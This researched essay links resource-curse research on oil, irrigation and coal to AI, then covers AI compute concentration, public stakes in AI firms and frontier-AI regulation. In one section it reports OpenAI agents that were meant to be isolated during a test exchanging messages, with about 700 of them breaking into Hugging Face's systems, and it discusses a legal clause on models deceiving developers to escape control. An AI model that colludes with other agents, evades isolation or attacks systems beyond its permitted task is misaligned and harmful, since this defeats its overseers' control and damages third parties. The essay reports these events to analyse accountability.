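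The estimate of $b_1$ was −0.0346. Fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP in Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola, so the equation predicts that oil lowered each country's score by about a point and a half on the ten-point scale. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them first.

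The effect was smaller in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of twenty million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year. The country would lose 0.93 points after five years if its people had previously earned an average of $800 a year, but only 0.16 if they had earned $8,000.

Ross was less successful at explaining why oil had this effect. When he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the oil estimate shrank by 17 per cent. Adding government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Adding the number of soldiers made it slightly larger. None of these measures explained most of the link between oil and authoritarian rule. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people object to a new tax quickly or not at all.

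The oil estimate also fell by about 60 per cent when the model included a separate term for the Arabian Peninsula, though it remained statistically significant. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he gave every country its own constant, a result that became the main point of dispute over the next decade.

### Comparing a country with its own past

A separate constant for each country, which statisticians call a fixed effect, controls for every lasting difference between countries. The researcher can then test whether Saudi Arabia was less democratic when it had more oil income than when it had less, instead of comparing it with Denmark, where religion, colonial history or many other things could explain the difference.

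Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that this was the right question, and collected data going back to 1800 to answer it. They first examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in eight countries and to increase in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. They then analysed 163 countries together, using fixed effects, and found that more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

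Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected that most of the years covered could not show oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. They also pointed out that until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries, so rulers could hardly have used that money to buy loyalty. Governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

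If this explanation is right, the effect should appear only after the nationalisations. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate, 1.74 per cent a year with oil and 1.67 per cent without. Between 1981 and 2002 the rate was 3.70 per cent without oil and 1.56 per cent with it. At those rates, a dictatorship without oil would have had a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy over the 22 years, and one with oil a 29 per cent chance.

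The fixed-effects models showed a similar change. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil differ before and after a chosen year, the effect became negative and statistically significant from about 1982. But it was modest, accounting for at most about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy within authoritarian oil producers. They acknowledged that they could not prove nationalisation was the cause, because the records of when each government took control were too poor.

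The methods disagree partly because some compare an oil producer with its own past and others compare it with its neighbours. For example, two dictatorships might both score 20 out of 100 for democracy in 1975. By 2000, the one that sells more and more oil might reach 30, and the one without oil 60. The oil state grew more democratic as its income rose, but it fell 30 points behind its neighbour. Haber and Menaldo's country graphs compare each country with its own past, which misses a worldwide movement towards democracy that oil producers joined late. Comparing neighbours can mislead if they differ in something other than oil.

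Haber and Menaldo saw the need for a control group and, late in their article, compared producers with other countries in the same region. Andersen and Ross also found a negative effect after 1980 with that measure, and it was significant in three of their four tests. Fixed effects can also hide an effect of oil. Kuwait has been rich in oil and undemocratic for nearly all its independent history, so a constant for Kuwait accounts for most of the pattern, whether or not oil is responsible.

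The change around 1980 has another possible explanation. Of the eleven countries that were already significant oil producers in 1960, six lie on the Persian Gulf. The democratic revolutions of the 1980s and 1990s mostly took place in Latin America, eastern Europe, East Asia and Africa, so something about the Gulf other than oil may have kept them away. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner found large differences between regions in the existing research. Based on their own results, they argued that the pattern came from particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, and that scholars had mistaken it for a worldwide rule. Work by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, thought that researchers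 were perhaps further from agreement than a decade earlier.

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim, that dictatorships with oil have been harder to replace since about 1980 than those without it. Several studies find that oil does not, on average, turn democracies into dictatorships.

### Norway before and after oil

In Ross's list of countries by reliance on oil, Norway comes between Syria and Iran. Its fuel exports were 13.5 per cent of GDP in 1995, compared with 15 per cent in Syria. Yet Norway has remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

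Norway adopted a constitution in 1814, and by 1884 its parliament could force a government to resign. All adult men could vote from 1898 and women from 1913. Phillips Petroleum found the first big oil field, Ekofisk, in 1969. By then, voters, newspapers and an established civil service were used to questioning politicians, so politicians had to decide what to do with the oil money under their scrutiny.

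In 1972 Norway's parliament set up a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate Petroleum Directorate to regulate the industry. The United States split the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason two years later. Statoil became so rich that politicians worried about its influence, and from 1985 they sent much of its income directly to the state. The government now puts its oil income into a savings fund, and parliament decides how much to withdraw for each budget. Since 2017 the guideline has been about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, including a 25 per cent sales tax on most goods. The first step in the rentier argument is that oil income replaces taxes, but in Norway it has added to them.

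But Norway was also prosperous before it found oil, and Ross's equation predicts little harm to a prosperous country whatever its institutions. Frederick van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, lists both Botswana and Norway as countries that managed their resources well. Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, found diamonds the next year, and has held regular elections ever since. This suggests that a country may not need to be rich before it finds resources to avoid the harm. But one party governed Botswana for 58 years before voters removed it in 2024, and diamond money may have helped it stay in power.

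Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, will be a harder test of existing institutions. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find serious threats to its democracy, but they attribute these to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and to politicians' weak commitment to democratic rules. They argue that oil has not transformed the country's politics as the theory predicts.

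### Coal miners and pipelines

Workers can put pressure on rulers by withholding labour, much as taxpayers can by withholding money. The historian Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that the kind of fuel a country uses affects how much power its workers have. In the late nineteenth century, industrial cities depended on coal. Large numbers of men dug it underground, where managers could not easily watch them, and others moved it along a few railways and canals. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could therefore stop much of the economy by striking together. Mitchell thinks this threat helped workers in Europe win the vote, pensions and the right to organise.

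Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the energy it supplies. They work above ground under supervision, and pumps and pipelines move much of the oil. Tankers can change course, so a strike in one port or country need not cut off the customer. Mitchell adds that American officials after 1945 encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil partly to weaken the miners. More than a tenth of the aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, paid for oil.

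His account, unlike Ross's statistics, offers a reason why ordinary people might lose power even in a country that imports its oil. But coal miners' strikes often failed. British unions called off their general strike in 1926 after nine days, and the miners who stayed out for months longer went back on worse terms. Oil workers, meanwhile, have sometimes had enormous power. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oil fields stopped most of the country's exports and helped to bring down the shah, whose government had spent much of its oil income on the military. China mines about half the world's coal, yet its miners have not won competitive elections. Control over a supply route seems to help workers only if they can organise and the government can't easily wait them out or replace them.

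### Irrigation and despotism

Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian of China, made a much older version of the argument that a technology can free rulers from needing their subjects' consent. In *Oriental Despotism* (1957) he claimed that farming in dry regions required large dams and canals, which only a central authority could build. The officials who organised thousands of labourers to dig a canal could also count, tax and conscript them. Landowners, priests and merchants had no comparable organisation, so nobody could restrain the state. He applied this argument to ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and imperial China.

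The rulers Wittfogel described still needed labour and taxes, but they did not need their subjects' consent because they could compel both. An oil state may need very little of either. Archaeologists objected that many early irrigation works were small and local, and that in several places strong states appeared before large canals did. Farmers have often run irrigation systems themselves. In Valencia, Spain, judges elected by farmers have settled water disputes for centuries.

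Jeanet Bentzen, Nicolai Kaarsen and Asger Wingender tested the connection in "Irrigation and Autocracy" (2017). Because a strong government might build more canals, they used climate and geography, rather than the amount of irrigated land, to estimate where farming would have depended on irrigation whoever ruled. Countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today, on a scale from −10 to 10, than countries that relied on rain. They found a similar pattern between regions of the same country, which differences in national history cannot explain.

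These results support Wittfogel's correlation better than his explanation. Bentzen and her colleagues attribute the correlation to landowners rather than officials. They argue that in a dry region, a family that controls the water also controls the only good land, and can grow strong enough to resist democracy. They found that land ownership was more unequal where farming depended on irrigation, both in modern countries and in older societies that anthropologists had described. But much of the Middle East and Central Asia is dry, so the comparison between countries shares some of the regional problem in the research on oil.

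### States that no longer need workers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the rentier argument to AI. If machines can do nearly all paid work, companies and governments can earn most of their income from computing power. People would then resemble the citizens of an oil state, whose work adds little to the treasury. In a newsletter piece also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago stresses that this would weaken the incentive to invest in people. Governments and employers now get a return on schooling because educated people produce more. Without that return, a powerful organisation would pay for schools only from goodwill or because somebody could force it to. Drago and Laine want developers to favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and want democratic institutions to become stronger before the change.

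*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, takes the argument further. A modern state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police, and it responds to them partly because they could stop. AI could replace them in each role, one at a time, while elections and constitutions stayed in place. Unlike an AI-enabled coup, this would not require anyone to seize power. A general strike would lose its force if the economy could carry on without the strikers, and a government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing orders.

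No oil state has tested so strong a claim, because even the richest still need soldiers. Iran's old government collapsed in February 1979 when its soldiers declared themselves neutral. Qatar may come closest to an economy that does not need its citizens' labour, since foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its residents and do most of the work.

Citizens of the Gulf states are often well off, which complicates the prediction that people will become poor once rulers don't need them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models before governments lose their incentive to do so, wrongly states that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries, and both provide citizens with free schools and hospitals. Their rulers evidently have other reasons to spend on the population, including the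 wish to avoid a revolt. Citizens receive substantial benefits but cannot hold the government to account or remove it, so the Gulf states are much better evidence that AI could weaken accountability than that it could make people poor.

Oil and AI also differ in who receives the money. Foreign buyers pay an oil state directly, but AI companies are mostly private and a government has to tax them, so the companies would be the first to gain independence from workers. A government that depended on taxes from five AI companies might have to listen closely to them. This would not help citizens much, but it is a different danger from a ruler who answers to nobody.

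Both arguments assume that AI will replace most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. That is not a safe assumption, because if AI weakened schools, courts and markets, the damage might also slow the companies building it. Existing democracies have another defence, since people who lose their jobs keep the vote. The main disagreement is over whether they could keep it for long without economic power. The oil studies cannot settle this, because no democracy has yet stopped needing its workers.

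### Shares for the public

In 2026 American politicians and companies discussed giving the public part of the income from AI. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Associated Press. Shortly beforehand, PYMNTS reported that the government would take half the stock of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, hold voting shares, and have as many board seats as the other owners.

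OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*, The Decoder's summary of a July Financial Times report, describes early talks about a fund to which every leading American developer would give 5 per cent of its shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the share at 1 to 5 per cent. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

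At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 per cent was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of that each year, everyone would get

$$\frac{\$42.6\text{ billion} \times 0.04}{340\text{ million}} \approx \$5.$$

A half stake in OpenAI would pay each person $50. The amount would grow if other companies joined or share prices rose. By comparison, Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025.

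A dividend by itself gives people no control, because receiving it does not entitle them to question a manager, see a safety report or vote on a director. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of new spending on wages, housing and benefits, but this gave Saudis no say over the oil company.

Alaskans have some influence over their fund through voting. They created it by approving a constitutional amendment in 1976. In 1999 about 83 per cent of voters opposed using its earnings to pay for state government, and politicians left the dividend alone for years. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators and the governor could set the amount annually. The size of the dividend has dominated state elections since. The dividend gave people a strong reason to watch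 the fund, but it has not given them more say over where companies drill.

Voting shares and board seats, as in the Sanders plan, would give the government real power over AI companies, including access to information outsiders lack. But citizens could influence the government's directors only through elections that are also about many other things. The Tennessee Valley Authority's customers have much the same problem. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that a public stake also raises questions about conflicts in regulation. If the government delays an unsafe model and the company's shares fall, the public fund loses money. A regulator would then face a conflict like the one in the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. The Decoder adds that a government with a stake would be more likely to rescue OpenAI if it were in financial trouble.

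If the Treasury could spend the fund's earnings as it liked, the government would depend less on taxpayers and be a little more like an oil state. A rule that sent the earnings to citizens would avoid this, provided politicians could not cut the payment from year to year, as Alaska's governor and legislature can.

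## Who controls AI compute and who can call them to account

A public stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would make the government part-owner of a company that owns very few of the chips it uses. Cloud companies own most of them, and other companies designed and manufactured them. The design, manufacture, ownership and use of chips are each concentrated to a different degree, and a law that covers one may not cover the others.

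### From the chip factory to the data centre

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon. A manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors that another company has designed. Advanced packaging then joins each processor to fast memory.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored these steps on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). ASML's monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. Packaging scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 per cent of it, and high-bandwidth memory, which has three makers, scores 4,174. *TSMC Captures 70% of Global Chip Market as AI Demand Soars* (2026) puts TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for all kinds of chips at nearly 70 per cent in 2025 and Samsung's at 7.2 per cent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 4,900.

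Nvidia designs most AI chips. Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, allow a rough estimate of Nvidia's share. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the common unit. Owners other than the five largest American hyperscalers had about 5.75 million of that. Roughly 600,000 of their share came from Huawei and other non-Nvidia chips in China, and nearly all of the remaining 5.15 million was Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. If 5.15 million is the other 40 per cent, Nvidia's total is about 12.9 million, or 64 per cent of the world's. Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up another 20 per cent, and the HHI for chip design is about 4,600. It would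 be about 4,300 if the hyperscalers owned 58 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, and about 5,000 if they owned 62 per cent.

Ownership is much less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 852,000, and the AI developer xAI about 550,000. Their shares give

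$$25^2 + 17.5^2 + 12.5^2 + 11.25^2 + 5^2 + 4.3^2 + 2.75^2 \approx 1{,}265.$$

Other owners hold the remaining 22 per cent or so. If none of them is bigger than CoreWeave, they add at most 90 points to the HHI, bringing it to about 1,300, which is equivalent to between seven and eight equal owners. Akimitsu's separate figure for cloud platforms is similar, at 1,410.

| Layer | Largest holder | HHI |
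|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Contract chip manufacture | TSMC, nearly 70% | about 4,900 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 64% | about 4,600 |
| High-bandwidth memory | three suppliers | 4,174 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, about 25% | about 1,300 |

If other owners' holdings stayed the same, Google would need about 8.7 million H100-equivalents to push the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for compute ownership above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Epoch's range for Google's TPUs, which make up most of its fleet, is only 3.1 to 4.5 million, so errors in the estimate probably don't explain the low index score.

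The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* presumes that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves either the HHI above 1,800 or the merged company with a share above 30 per cent. On these estimates, Microsoft and Amazon, the second and third largest owners of AI compute, could combine their chips and narrowly miss both the 1,800 and 30 per cent thresholds. The HHI would rise by 2 × 17.5 × 12.5, or about 440 points, to between 1,700 and 1,800, and the merged company would have just under 30 per cent. In practice, the agencies would look at the markets in which customers buy, such as cloud rental, and they can challenge a merger even when the presumption does not apply.

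The result is much higher if one counts governments instead of companies. The seven American companies in the calculation own about 78 per cent of the compute, and squaring that share alone gives about 6,100. Legal authority over the owners is therefore far more concentrated than ownership. The United States government can tax these companies, sue them at home and summon their executives. Most other governments can mainly set conditions for doing business in their territory.

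Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands, which leaves export controls and industrial policy. He also points out that an expensive input barely changes the price of the final product, since it is a small part of the cost, so the main danger is losing the supply altogether. His argument is persuasive for the supply of new chips. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* notes that Nvidia reportedly secured more than 60 per cent of TSMC's main advanced packaging capacity for 2025 and 2026, and a rival with a better design might have found nobody to package it. But ASML has little control over how anyone uses a chip that is already running. The owners and the labs matter more for the use of AI, even though their scores are lower.

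### How Epoch counts the chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its newsletter describes the same change as a rise from about 60 per cent to about two thirds. There is no official figure to check these against, because most owners do not publish how many AI chips they have.

Epoch estimates the number of chips sold from the chip designers' revenue and estimated average prices. It then divides the sales among buyers. Nvidia has said, for example, that its largest cloud customers account for about half its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch checks the result against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. This check works fairly well for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, but badly for Amazon, which also spends heavily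 on warehouses, and for Google, which builds data centres around its own chips.

CoreWeave's chip count is easier to estimate because it is a listed company that does little besides provide AI compute. It disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch adjusted that ratio for newer chips and used it to estimate chip numbers from CoreWeave's later power disclosures. Readers can check this arithmetic, but they can't check the analysts' private estimates for the hyperscalers.

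Epoch converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing the maximum number of simple calculations they can do per second. A newer Google chip counts as 2.3 H100s on this measure, which ignores memory and software, although both also affect how useful a chip is. Epoch also counts chips when they are sold, but installing them takes months. If the delay is three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it is six months, about 12 million were running.

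The biggest gap in the data is China. Epoch attributes just over 5 per cent of the world's compute to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips. It estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100s in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Nvidia has officially sold there since 2022. At the top of that range, smuggling would raise China's share to about 13 per cent. Export controls are among the strictest rules on AI chips, but the agencies that enforce them apparently don't know how many chips are smuggled to within a million.

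Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without applying strict legal criteria, and outside investors share ownership of some data centres, including xAI's Colossus 2. Finding out who could legally switch off a particular cluster would require reading the contracts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents leave out private deals, and that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce a system together.

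### Companies that own chips and companies that rent them

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab just under 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 615,000. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips among its lab, its cloud customers and services such as search.

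Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of what was running if installation takes three months. Counting only these five, the HHI is about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. When their shares are measured against all running compute, they contribute only about 330 points. The larger figure is more relevant to who can train the most capable models, and the smaller one to AI chips in general, many of which are used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or run smaller models.

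Use of AI compute may become more concentrated even if ownership doesn't. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world total triples, their share will double in two and a half years. Epoch offers this scenario as an illustration, and it would require spending on chips to keep growing very fast.

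A lab decides what to train, what the model may do, which safety tests to run and whether to release it. Its staff also know the most about how the model behaves. The owner of the chips knows less but can affect every tenant. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out, such firms can allocate scarce capacity, change the terms or refuse to serve a customer. In Bovens's terms, a regulator should go to the lab for an explanation but may need the chip owner's help to stop something.

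Some companies develop AI models and also control compute that their competitors use. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute and rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay xAI, another competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. xAI can now earn money from Anthropic's success, but it also controls machines Anthropic depends on.

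Labs have reduced this dependence by renting from several owners. OpenAI, which once relied on Microsoft, now also uses Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Losing one supplier would hurt the company but probably not stop it. A small developer or a university has less choice and may lack the money to build its own data centre. Fewer organisations of any size now run their own machines. Network World cites an estimate that companies' own premises held 32 per cent of all data-centre capacity, down from 56 per cent in 2018.

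The division also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. A business can use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Microsoft runs. OpenAI earns part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips. Epoch leaves them out of OpenAI's total, and including them might add about 25 per cent. If such a model caused harm, OpenAI could blame the way Microsoft ran it and Microsoft could blame the way OpenAI trained it, as the ferry company blamed the agency that supplied its crew.

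### What the law requires of models and of chips

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover all three parts of accountability: information, questioning and consequences.

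The stricter duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach that total in about a month. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act uses compute to decide which models to regulate, but it places the duties on the company that provides the model, so a company that only rents out its chips has no duties under these provisions, even if it owns five million of them.

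California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and works in a similar way, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers above the compute threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, a protection that scientists whose jobs depended on an Atomic Energy Commission clearance did not have. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic would pay to rent Colossus for 35 minutes at $15 billion a year.

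New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's.

The United States briefly planned a reporting duty tied to compute. In October 2023 President Biden ordered that companies report the existence, location and capacity of very large computing clusters to the federal government. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of 50,000 H100 chips. Google's chips would have filled about a hundred clusters of that size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. American export controls still apply to chips, but they mainly govern who receives them and where, and place few limits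 on how an American owner uses them at home.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could improve the information that directors receive, but a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law. The accord covers most of the leading American labs but omits Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, which together own about 35 per cent of the world's total on Epoch's figures.

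Congress could require answers that are only voluntary under the accord, because its committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. The majority party in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and so largely decides which companies the committees question. The members elected in November 2026 take their seats on 3 January 2027, so the election did not immediately change who held that power.

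### Who learned what in the two incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

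The public got a detailed account on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, when OpenAI and two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another during a test, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Outsiders do not usually get to examine an AI company's records so soon.

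OpenAI itself imposed the first known consequence. On 18 August it said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach. At the end of that month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

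It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Most clauses in the law's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and breaking into a company's servers may cause none of these. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree over whether 700 agents attacking a company during a cybersecurity test meet that description.

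The other incident involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI reported it to the government in September, two to four months later. The delay does not by itself show that OpenAI hid anything, because a company cannot report an incident before noticing it. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Such a deadline penalizes a developer for staying silent about a known incident but not for failing to look for incidents, and a developer with poor monitoring may have less to report than a careful one.

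### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense that prohibited using the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

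Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under another law while it considered the case.

The department had a reasonable argument that Anthropic's managers, whom nobody elected, should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, because voters choose the government that commands the armed forces. But the department could already buy from another company. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other customers, and the government had to explain that to a judge in public because Anthropic had made its refusal public. The telegraph companies of 1945 also had legal doubts, but they kept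 them private, and no court examined Project SHAMROCK while it was running.

Anthropic's refusal limited what the military could do with the company's own models, but like Qwest's reported refusal, it could not stop the government from getting much the same thing elsewhere.

The government could also put pressure on Anthropic through its compute suppliers. Hegseth announced on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supplied most of Anthropic's computing power, also sold cloud services to the military. Anthropic replied that the law applied only to the use of its models in military contracts. If Hegseth's broader ban had taken effect, Amazon and Google would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power without the government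 regulating any model.

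## Which lessons carry over to AI compute

A single case from the history of nuclear energy or telephones is enough to show that something could happen with AI compute. For example, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) classified medical reports because they feared lawsuits, so officials in charge of AI could do something similar. A claim that it will happen again, or that an old remedy will work again, also requires evidence that the two situations are alike in whatever produced the result.

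Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that much of this literature does not depend on the two technologies being very similar, in reply to the usual objection that AI is software with countless uses while a nuclear weapon is a physical device with one.

Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear policy. One group adapted deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries discourage each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's data centres. Others look to nuclear history for warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in the American lead and rejected it. That rejection can still serve as a warning,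 even though circumstances differ today. Authors can also cite the plan to argue that governments have seriously discussed ideas this radical before.

Hatz's sample also has a selection problem, because she included only works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. A scholar who thought the comparison worthless would probably not appear. Her review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the right answer. Some of the writers she reviewed admit that there has been only one nuclear age, which nobody can rerun with different decisions. Adding telephones, electricity and oil helps, though most of those cases come from one country in one century.

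### How AI compute differs from the older technologies

The AEC owned its plants, whereas private companies own most AI chips. Warnings about an agency that classifies its own mistakes therefore apply most directly to AI that a government builds or buys. AT&T is a closer precedent for the private companies.

Many developers also rent their compute, so the owner is a second party that can stop them, whereas the AEC had no outside owner who could cut off its access. Sastry and colleagues explain that whoever physically holds a chip can shut out its users by disconnecting it from the network.

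The same AI chips can serve very different purposes. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 per cent has a good idea what it is for, but cannot tell from the hardware whether 50,000 AI chips are being used to recommend videos or to train a model that can break into banks' computer systems.

AI also changes much faster than telephones did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company was broken up a little over nine years later. If the doubling continued through a case of that length, which is far from certain, training compute would grow about 260,000-fold.

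The last difference probably matters most. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost, which is impossible with plutonium. Taking away a developer's chips doesn't affect copies that other people already have.

These differences weaken lessons about incentives much less than lessons that depend on the physical technology, such as how to inspect it. An official whose career depends on an industry's growth has a reason to overlook its dangers, whether the industry builds reactors or language models.

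### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues begin their case for governing AI through compute by arguing that large clusters are easy to find. They cite an estimate that in 2023 there were only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the size class that major cloud companies use for the largest training runs. A regulator could list and visit all of them.

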